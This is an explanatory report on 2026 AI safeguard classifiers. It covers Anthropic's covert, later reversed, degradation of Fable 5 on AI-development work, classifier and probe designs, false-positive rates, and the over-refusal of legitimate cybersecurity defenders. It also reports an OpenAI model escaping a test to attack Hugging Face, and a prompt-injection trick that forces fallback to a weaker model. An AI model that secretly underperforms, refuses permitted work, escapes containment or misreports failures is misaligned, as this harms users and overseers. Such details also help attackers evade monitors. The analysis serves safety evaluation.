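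Anthropic could narrow its block on biology because most people who ask about the subject don't need the dangerous ability. Explaining a cholesterol reading takes no skill in designing viruses, so Anthropic could allow everyday medical questions and still block research ones. Debugging is different, because fixing even a beginner's crash may require the model to find a vulnerability.

### The hidden limits on AI development

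In the original system card, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier AI development, but less well and without any sign to users. At first, then, the restriction was neither a block nor a trained refusal. It covered work such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on.

Anthropic named several ways to make a capable model temporarily worse at something. It could change the prompt before the model read it, add a small set of extra trained weights, or use a steering vector, which pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. Anthropic later disclosed that early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

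The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the people it worried about most were the most likely to ignore the terms.

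Researchers noticed the passage within hours, and many were furious. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the covert limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage" and said they supported the view that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that they would hamper people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Anthropic had said the limits would not affect the vast majority of coding work, but a cancer researcher who got a disappointing answer had no way to check whether the limits were the cause.

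Late on 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic gave in. Requests that triggered the filter would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as they did for biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation for having hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, which takes time, while a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly and released quickly with very few false positives. The company apologised, said that hiding the safeguard had been the wrong trade-off, and warned that the visible version would catch more harmless requests.

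The engineering part of this argument is sound. An attacker learns from each notice that an attempt has triggered the filter, and can keep rewording until the notices stop. To keep reworded requests from getting through, the provider also has to block requests similar to the ones it cares about.

But hiding a filter also hides its mistakes. Users can't report a false positive they never see, so the provider loses one of its best ways to correct the filter, and outsiders can't check a figure such as 0.03%. Many people online were certain that the true rate was much higher. thezvi argues that this suspicion does more damage than the filter. In thezvi's example, it is worse for users responsible for 3% of requests to worry that Fable 5 is secretly limited than for the provider to openly send 0.3% of requests to Opus 4.8, even though 0.3% is ten times the share that the hidden limits were supposed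 to affect. The percentages are only illustrative, but the argument is convincing, because people who rely on a model for research need to know whether a bad answer means that their idea is bad or that the provider has interfered.

Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether rather than just make it visible. In *Behold Mythos!*, The Batch, a newsletter on AI, compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write competing software, which it considers unreasonable. Anthropic gave a safety reason, but the restriction also protects its business, and it is difficult to tell how much each influenced the decision.

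### Irregular's criteria for refusing

Irregular proposes a finer way to decide which cybersecurity requests to refuse. The provider first checks whether a request belongs to a dual-use subject, then considers four things about the request.

One factor in deciding what to withhold is how strongly the request itself points to harm. For example, encrypting large parts of a file system in a non-standard way looks more like ransomware (software that locks up files for money) than like a privacy measure. Another factor is technical difficulty. The proposal described earlier is that providers should leave undergraduate-level knowledge open and ask for some verification above that level.

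Irregular would also look at the user's history. A new customer who immediately asks for advanced attack techniques is more worrying than one with a long record of defensive work. Timing also matters. A provider might refuse to write an exploit for a flaw that has just become public, because many systems still lack the patch, but help with an older flaw that most systems should have patched by now.

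Under these criteria, the shop's programmer gets help. The request shows no sign of harm and the mistake is elementary, so it matters little that the account may be new or that the bug is recent. The criteria are harder to apply to more serious work, because a patient attacker can build up an innocent history, and defenders have the most reason to test their systems in the days after a flaw becomes public, when Irregular would be strictest.

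Irregular doesn't expect a provider to get all this right at once. It recommends starting with basic monitoring that also covers refused requests, and adding finer rules as evidence comes in.

### When a subject-wide block makes sense

A provider with a new model often lacks that evidence. If the model might contribute to a catastrophe and the provider can't yet separate the dangerous requests from the rest, temporarily blocking the whole subject may be the only responsible way to release it. thezvi points out that the public was never going to get Mythos without safeguards. The choice was between Fable 5 with crude filters and Opus 4.8 for everything, so a user whom the filter sends to Opus 4.8 is no worse off than if Anthropic had not released Fable 5.

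The biology block fits this description well. The possible harm was extreme, people in other fields got the model without waiting about two months for the revised filter, and Anthropic has since allowed most everyday biology questions again. But it has kept professional research blocked through two further releases. That part of the block can no longer be justified as a stopgap, so Anthropic now has to defend it as a lasting policy.

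The case for blocking AI development is weaker, since Anthropic itself was unsure how serious the danger was and stood to gain commercially.

A subject-wide block on software vulnerabilities is hard to defend even as a stopgap. A block broad enough to work would also stop the model from debugging, and programmers would then have little reason to want the model early.

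## Classifiers that block more than they need to

A classifier can separate requests more finely than a topic filter does. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic wrote that it did not intend to block everything to do with cybersecurity, because it wants defenders to be able to scan their own code for flaws. Its classifiers are meant to pick out the dangerous requests, but Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests it considers probably harmless as well.

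### From request to notice

Suppose the shop's programmer sends the crashing function to a model that has a classifier in front of it. The classifier is also a language model, usually a smaller one, that developers have retrained to output a number instead of prose. It reads the request, and in most designs it or a second classifier also reads the answer as the model writes it.

The classifier's score is roughly the probability that the text is harmful. The question about the missing bounds check might score, say, 0.02, and a request for ransomware 0.98. The provider chooses a threshold, such as 0.5. If the score is below it, the programmer gets the answer without noticing the classifier; if it is above, the system intervenes.

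*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind from Anthropic. One classifier reads the request. Another reads the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and estimates from the part written so far whether the whole answer will be harmful. The answer stops as soon as a score crosses the threshold, perhaps in mid-sentence. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a final check, but the system can't take back what is already on the screen. During one trial, a software error delayed the stop and let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester's apparent success came from that error.

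When a classifier blocks a request on Fable 5, a notice appears and the request falls back to an Opus model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the fallback is used because Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete high-risk requests, though it could reproduce the Amazon results.

### Rules, examples and thresholds

Developers train a classifier on examples, which Sharma and colleagues generated from a constitution like the one behind Fable 5's biology filter. The permitted half of their chemistry version includes high-school chemistry and common medications, and the restricted half includes buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these, rewrote them in the form of known jailbreaks, and added harmless requests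 from contractors. They found that the permitted half of the constitution was essential for limiting over-refusal.

The researchers first decided how many false positives they would tolerate. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point in false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers, discarded any that broke their limits, and chose the remaining combination that caught the most jailbreaks.

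People often cite the paper for its human trial, in which about 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of them got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

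A second version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more practical. The researchers ran automated tests on it with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in its training. The model refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

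So the human trial and the low refusal rate belong to different systems. The paper also suggests that classifiers with a wider remit may block more harmless traffic. When the improved method covered all four kinds of weapon, false positives came to about 1.74% of traffic.

### A cheaper check on every exchange

The 2025 design could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. Testers got past it less often, but running it took 50% more compute.

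To reduce computation, the researchers put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier screened all traffic and passed on about a tenth of it. It could be oversensitive because its flags led to a check by the larger classifier rather than a refusal.

In the final version a linear probe does the first check. A probe is a simple formula that developers apply to the guarded model's internal calculations. The computer has to perform those calculations anyway to write the answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. In training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single alarming word would not be enough to stop an answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two raw scores:

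```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

The paper compares four systems. A "serious breach" in the table means an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
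| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

If the 2025 design added about 25% to the cost of running a model, the newest one would add less than 1%. The breach rates are less certain than they look because they rest on only 13, two, five and one breaches respectively. Attackers breached the final system once in about 1,736 hours of attempts.

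Figures from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that their new system cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% when they ran the older design themselves to 0.05%. They present a larger improvement by comparing the 0.05% with the 0.38% of a year earlier. The new system refuses slightly more than the version just before it. They measured the 0.05% over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it includes any harmful requests that the system was right to flag.

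We can't learn much about code from these papers, because both deal with weapons of mass destruction. Hardly anyone asks Claude about those, so a strict classifier barely affects the average user. It affects chemists more. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and the later team's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. Programmers asking about crashes are in the same position as the chemists, but there are a great many of them.

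At Fable 5's launch, the reported share of sessions with a fallback was under 5%. The Hacker News points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on interruptions of harmless work. Anthropic deliberately made the cybersecurity classifier broad, so that it covered steps of an attack such as scouting out a network, as well as writing exploits.

### Four kinds of security work

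Anthropic later published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
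| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic judges that prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, though it admits that defenders regularly do some of the same things. High-risk uses are the daily work of security professionals. In a penetration test, for example, a system's owner hires people to break into it and report how they did it.

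The list is more permissive about vulnerability discovery than Anthropic's announcement of 30 June, because the treatment now depends on the flaw. If many public models can find it, Anthropic thinks it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix it as well. If only Fable 5 can find it, Anthropic wants to keep that help from attackers. (The company later went further and gave permission to search source code.)

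### One request in two categories

Suppose the maintainers of a video library have a crash that happens once in a thousand runs, and several other models have failed to explain it. They paste the code into Fable 5 and ask what is wrong. The model traces the crash to a subtle memory error that lets an attacker take over the machine. The request is correctly labeled benign, because it is debugging, and also high-risk, because answering it means finding a flaw that other models miss.

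A classifier that checks only the request has very little information to use, because the maintainers themselves don't yet know what the bug is. One that checks the answer can detect the flaw, but to apply Anthropic's rule it would also need to estimate whether other models could have found it, which the conversation doesn't show. In practice, a classifier has to rely on signs of difficulty, and Anthropic says it is targeting very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. Difficulty is a reasonable but unreliable guide. For example, the FFmpeg flaw that automated tools kept missing was in a single line of code.

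The line between the categories also moves as other tools improve. In discussing how to grade jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then, before any other tool could, would have given an attacker a large advantage, but finding it today gives none because every scanner detects it. Similarly, whenever another company releases a better model, some flaws move from high risk to low risk, and Fable 5's classifiers are out of date until Anthropic retrains them.

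Even a classifier that applied the rule perfectly would block Fable 5 on the bugs that other models cannot solve, then send the request to one of those models. Attackers would gain most from the same bugs, so better filtering won't fully remove the conflict between allowing repairs and preventing misuse.

### The safety margin

Real classifiers' scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap. An attacker's request for an exploit, presented as routine maintenance, might score 0.4, and so might an honest programmer's question about an alarming bug. If the provider blocks only requests that score above 0.5, both get an answer. If it lowers the threshold to 0.2, it blocks both, along with every other request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. The harmless requests in that range make up the safety margin.

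Anthropic says that a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through, and that it made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted this so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. With this margin, the classifiers block much of the low-risk category and some ordinary debugging.

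A wide margin also protects against jailbreaks, because rewording a request may lower its score a little, but not enough to get it past the classifier. An attacker who does get past it may reach only the requests at the edge, which are probably harmless. Anthropic described the Amazon result this way.

The provider chooses the width of the margin and can change it in an afternoon by moving a threshold. The overlap depends on how well the classifier tells requests apart, so reducing it takes better rules and training data. The August revision of the biology classifier was this second kind of work, and Anthropic's diagram of the new boundary shows that the company still kept a margin.

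### A million requests

A classifier with excellent scores can still be wrong about nearly all the requests it flags, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a hypothetical provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

```
true alarms  =     100 × 99% =    99
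false alarms = 999,900 ×  1% = 9,999
```

The classifier has raised 10,098 alarms, and about one in 102 is correct. A provider that banned everyone it flagged would mostly ban honest customers, which is a good reason to respond with a fallback rather than an accusation.

Reducing false positives would raise the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the one harmful request the classifier misses. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 1%, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and one alarm in six would be real. The proportion of requests that are harmful matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million were harmful, the original classifier would raise 9,900 true alarms and 9,900 false ones.

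The same numbers can be used to judge a safety margin. Suppose the provider widens the margin to catch the last harmful request, and wrong flags rise from 1% to 2%. The provider then blocks another 9,999 harmless requests to stop one harmful one. This is worth doing if the harm is more than 9,999 times as bad as getting a weaker answer from an older model. Help with a biological weapon is obviously that harmful, but it is hard to see how help finding a bug could be if three other public models would also have found it.

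False positive rates per request also understate how often classifiers disrupt long sessions. A coding agent, a model that works through a task by itself, may go through hundreds of exchanges, and a block in any one of them can interrupt the work. If each exchange has an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in a session of *n* exchanges is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 50 exchanges and 39% for 500.

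Treating false positives as independent is a simplification, because they cluster. Someone restyling a web page may never see one, while someone repairing memory errors may see several in an afternoon. For the same average rate, clustered false positives interrupt fewer sessions but interrupt each of those sessions more often. The interrupted sessions tend to be the ones that involve the shared ability.

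The calculation also shows that a rate per session isn't very informative. If 5% of sessions had one fallback each, fallbacks would affect about 0.1% of exchanges at 50 exchanges per session, but about 1% at five. Programmers who run agents all day need the rate per exchange for their own kind of work.

### Who is asking

According to Anthropic, whether a request in the high-risk category is legitimate or harmful depends on context, including who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only text doesn't have this information, and more training cannot supply it.

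Suppose a thousand people send the same message with the same code. Of these, 999 maintain the software and one plans to attack it. The classifier gives them all the same score because its input is identical each time. The most accurate score is 0.001, the share of senders who mean harm. Wherever the provider sets the threshold, the system blocks all thousand people or none of them. Better training would bring the score closer to 0.001, but it would never separate the attacker from the rest.

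The training examples have the same gap. When a language model writes them from a constitution, as in Anthropic's design, no real person owns the code or sent the request, so developers can label an example by what it asks for but not by who asked.

Claims of ownership don't help, since anyone can make them. Clues inside the code don't help much either, because a company's name in a file shows who wrote it but also appears in stolen copies.

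### Whole sessions and 30 days of logs

Reading more text does help with harmful tasks that people spread over many innocent-looking requests, because a classifier that reads the whole session can take earlier messages into account. For example, a user might ask for a bug fix and then ask how to find servers that still run the old version. The second request suggests that the user may want to exploit the bug, but by then the user already has the fix.

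When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would keep all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of the same class for 30 days, including traffic from customers who reach the models through other companies' services. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic wants the data to detect new attacks and jailbreaks that stretch over many requests. It promised not to train on the data, to record every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer.

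Suppose an account asks for repairs to forty unrelated open-source programs in a week and wants a test that triggers each flaw. Each request looks like maintenance on its own, but the full set might come from someone collecting flaws to attack or from a volunteer who fixes other people's software. The log gives the provider a reason to look more closely, and perhaps to ask the customer a question, but the provider still can't tell from it who owns the programs. The pattern is also harder to detect if an attacker spreads the requests over several accounts.

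Offline analysis of logs also comes too late to withhold an answer. It can lead to a ban or a better classifier, but only after the user has read the answer, and an attacker may need only one serious vulnerability. The delay matters less for attacks that take weeks of work with the model, since the provider may notice in time to interrupt them.

This policy reduces honest customers' privacy. *Behold Mythos!* notes that it applies to business data, and some companies have strict rules about where their source code may go. Companies with the most sensitive software have good reason to want the strongest model to look for bugs, but they may also be the least able to let a copy of their data be kept for 30 days.

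### The release pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

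News coverage tended to merge this release pause with another decision announced in the same essay, to delay pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well it follows human intentions and values. The training delay could end in January, while the release pause covers models Anthropic has already trained and lasts until a condition is met.

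Anthropic has put more people on the problem, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company has since moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Its shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement.

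More staff and better training data should reduce the overlap between harmful and harmless scores, and Anthropic could then narrow the safety margin without missing more attacks. But the more capable a new model is than other public models, the larger the share of bugs it finds during ordinary debugging that none of the others can find, and those are the bugs to block under Anthropic's own categories.

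## What the blocking costs ordinary users

The rate at which classifiers interrupt ordinary work depends heavily on whether it is measured per run or per turn. In a test published in September 2026, Anthropic had Fable 5.1 rebuild existing programs in long runs with its safety classifiers switched on. A fallback model completed at least one turn, or step, in 72% of the runs, but under 1% of all turns. The share of runs is much higher because each long run contains many turns in which a classifier can trigger.

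### Sessions, runs and turns

The launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, includes fallbacks on biology and on attempts to copy the model as well as on security work. It predates the stricter classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave a relative figure instead. Kelly, on the blog of the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's promise to users of Claude Code, its coding agent, of "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) says more cautiously that some users could see a reduction of roughly that size. Anthropic published no starting rate. A session that used to have ten interruptions would now have four, which is better but still a lot, and it would still count as one interrupted session. So readers can't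 take 60% off the launch figure and conclude that 2% of sessions now have a fallback.

Anthropic measures the improvement against the "previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean the ones from launch or the stricter ones from July. If it means July's, part of the improvement only reverses an increase in blocking that Anthropic had introduced two months earlier. Another part probably comes from a change of policy, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code and Fable 5 was supposed to refuse.

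Anthropic also uses "false positive" more narrowly than most users would. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A harmless request inside the safety margin does not count, because Anthropic intends to block it, but a programmer who makes such a request still gets the weaker model. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, so a fall in false positives under this definition may overstate the improvement for users.

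Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, cites the June system card as showing that 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. In September, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon, a set of everyday tasks in office software, online shops and data analysis. Eleven of the 324 runs had a fallback, and the classifiers ended another four outright.

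| Figure | What it counts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback on any restricted subject | All use of Fable 5, June |
| About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session, against earlier safeguards | Claude Code with Fable 5.1, September |
| 20.9% | Runs with a fallback | Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, June |
| 3.4% | Runs with a fallback | Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon |
| 72% | Runs with at least one fallback turn | Fable 5.1 rebuilding programs |
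| Under 1% | Turns completed by the fallback model | The same runs |

The kind of work probably explains much of the spread. In the rebuilding test, the model gets a finished program without its source code and has to reproduce its behavior. That resembles reverse engineering, which attackers also do, whereas filling in a spreadsheet doesn't resemble an attacker's work. The rebuilding runs are also very long.

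Anthropic compared the classifiers more directly on defensive programming. It sampled security-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's had, but more than those on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The ranking is believable, but it depends on how the language model classified sessions as purely defensive, a task close to the one that is difficult for the classifiers.

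### Five points on Terminal-Bench

Testing the same model on the same tasks with and without the blocking shows how much worse the work gets, which an interruption rate doesn't. Anthropic's September results come close to such a test. They use Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that emphasizes computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, averaged over ten attempts at each task. Fable 5.1, which has identical weights, scored 55.8% over 15 attempts. The 5.1-point gap equals about 3.4 of the 66 tasks, or one in every 12 that Mythos 5.1 solved.

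The system card reports the scores without explaining the gap. In a footnote on the launch page, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes the footnote, concludes that the classifier flagged graphics code and proof software, which have nothing to do with security, and sent the tasks to a weaker model. This is probably right, but Anthropic didn't list the affected tasks, and a few of the 66 may involve security.

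The word "earlier" in the footnote suggests that Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with older safeguards than the ones it released. If so, customers lose less than five points.

The size of the gap is also statistically uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.5. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points. It is easy to believe that some gap exists, since sending some tasks to a weaker model should lower the score.

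Losing even a few points removes much of the reason to choose the strongest model. Opus 5, which has lighter safeguards, scored 52.3% on the same tasks. The new model's classifiers cut its lead over Opus 5 from 8.6 points to 3.5.

An older version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, shows a similar pattern. According to a summary of Anthropic's June results, Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. If a random fifth of the runs had gone to Opus 4.8 from the start, Fable 5 would have scored about one point below Mythos 5, but it scored 3.7 points below. Some of the extra loss may be noise, and some may come from switching models mid-task. The classifiers may also trigger most often on the tasks where the stronger model has the largest advantage. According to paddo, users insisted in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent after its return, until an outside benchmark group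 reran its tests and found that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

A block harms users more when no other model finishes the task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 zero on every task where the safeguards were triggered. The model still scored 77.9%, compared with 75.4% for Opus 5. On Toolathlon it scored 77.8%, slightly below the 79.9% that Opus 4.8 had reached with classifiers off. The four runs that the classifiers ended account for at most 1.2 points of that 2.1-point difference.

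### Defenders whose requests look like attacks

Most of these tasks have little or nothing to do with security, but defenders routinely have to discuss attacks. Until recently, researchers paid little attention to how often models refuse defenders' requests. Some well-known safety tests, such as HarmBench, measure only whether a model complies with harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score very well.

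Other test sets do measure over-refusal. OR-Bench (2024) is devoted to it, and FORTRESS (2025) measures it together with successful jailbreaks. CyberSecEval 2 reports a "false refusal rate" for cybersecurity, using synthetic prompts. These are convenient because their writers know each one is harmless, but the prompts may not resemble what a defender types during an attack.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) used real requests instead. The data were 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Everyone in the data had permission to do what they were doing, but the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

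The refusal rate varied between models, and even more between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off ways into it), 34.3% about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, and none about reading logs.

The researchers defined refusal broadly to include outright refusals, suggestions to consult a professional, and generic advice that avoided usable detail. They detected all of these by matching phrases in the answers. The broad definition makes sense for a student under attack, who gets no help from a vague answer, but it means the 12.2% is not comparable with a rate of outright refusals or of fallbacks.

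The models refused 30.5% of conversations containing words such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", against 11.2% of those without them. Campbell and colleagues call this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. But their percentages imply that only about 120 of the conversations contained such words, so the words cannot explain roughly 250 of the 291 refusals. In the team's further analysis, a simple program given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of permission could hardly predict refusals, while one given a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning predicted them well. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, so deleting a few alarming words would not have solved the problem.

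Most surprisingly, students who said that they were on the defending team, or that the competition was authorised, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused requests, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of the drop may be chance, since models sometimes answer a request they refused the first time. But it is also plausible that models have learned to associate such claims with attacks, because attackers often claim to be security researchers. The paper's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, deserves little weight because the published percentages imply that it is based on about ten conversations.

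All three models date from 2024, and current ones behave differently. The study also measured refusals by the models themselves, whereas on Fable 5.1 a separate classifier does most of the blocking. But it is still difficult to tell a defender from an attacker when both write nearly the same request. The researchers point out that an autonomous agent may have a harder time than the students did, because a person can rephrase a question or do the job by hand, while an agent might fail and report the task as complete.

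Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into the same difficulty in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. An autonomous AI agent had got into part of its systems, and the attacker's agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

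Hugging Face's staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own servers, which kept stolen credentials inside the company. The model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need one, though it says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

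Hugging Face didn't name the models that blocked it or count the refusals, so the incident can't be used to estimate a refusal rate and may not have involved Anthropic. It does show how much the content of a request matters. Log analysis is on Anthropic's list of harmless uses, and the students in the competition never met a refusal when they asked about logs, but a log of a serious attack contains the attack itself and can trigger a block. The blocking probably did Hugging Face little harm, since it had the hardware and expertise to run a large model itself, but many companies have neither.

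Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the attacker's agent had worked without restrictions while the defenders were blocked. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) later identified the attacker as an OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test with no human directing it. The episode is therefore little evidence of which models criminals choose, but Barr's point about the defenders is still valid.

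Complaints continued after the September release. paddo found a commenter on the forum Hacker News who belonged to Anthropic's verification programme and still called Fable unusable for detection engineering, the work of writing rules that recognise attacks. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, also told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

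### Tests that find almost no refusals

The problem looks negligible in other tests. Anthropic gave its coding agent 61 sensitive but permitted security requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities or interpreting the results of a penetration test, and repeated each one ten times. Mythos 5.1 helped in 98.4% of cases. In a broader test of harmless questions on sensitive subjects in seven languages, the model refused none when Anthropic ran it without extra instructions.

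Both results are compatible with the defenders' complaints, because Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers. The results show that the model itself will help, but a Fable 5.1 user who sends the same requests also has to get past classifiers that deliberately block penetration testing. The results therefore describe what verified customers get once the classifiers are lifted, and someone deciding whether to pay for Fable 5.1 could easily misread them.

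The choice of tasks can have the same effect even with the classifiers on. A test of short programming exercises with tidy code might never trigger them, while a week of work on a crashing video library could trigger them every day. An average over many customers hides how often this happens in specialist work, and one specialist's complaint doesn't show how rarely it may happen to everyone else.

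### The model that takes over

When a blocked request goes to an older model, the user is also exposed to that model's weaknesses, including its vulnerability to prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. If the agent follows them, it may send private files to the attacker or delete the user's data, and the user may never find out.

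For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested resistance to these attacks with fallbacks working as they do for customers. The security company Gray Swan supplied the benchmark and the automated attackers for the first three tests below, and Anthropic built the browser test. Some of the fallback rates are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Test | Share that went to a fallback model | Attacks that worked on the fallback | Attacks that worked on Fable 5.1 itself |
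|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected in public competitions | 23% | 1 of 1,653 (0.06%) | 4 of 5,471 (0.07%) |
| Automated attacker, coding | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Stronger automated attacker, coding | About 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Attacks through a web browser | 16% | 21 of about 176 (12%) | 8 of about 924 (0.9%) |

The fallback made no difference against the competition attacks. Every successful attack in both automated coding tests hit Opus 4.8, as did 20 of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test. paddo observes that the classifier sends the most dangerous-looking traffic to the model least able to resist it.

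The table probably exaggerates the difference between the models. The classifier routed the attempts between the models, so Opus 4.8 may have received the more aggressive ones. Gray Swan had also trained the first coding attacker against earlier Claude models, which presumably made it better at fooling them than at fooling a new one. Still, Anthropic attributes almost the entire gap between Fable 5.1 and its more resistant models in that test to the fallback, and says it is working on how the different classifiers interact.

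The fallback rates in the coding tests are also far higher than any programmer would normally see. The tests were deliberate attacks, repeated 200 times per scenario, and the hidden instructions may have triggered the cybersecurity classifier. An attacker could even benefit from this, because text that looks like hacking might cause the switch to Opus 4.8, which would then read the same hidden instructions with weaker defences.

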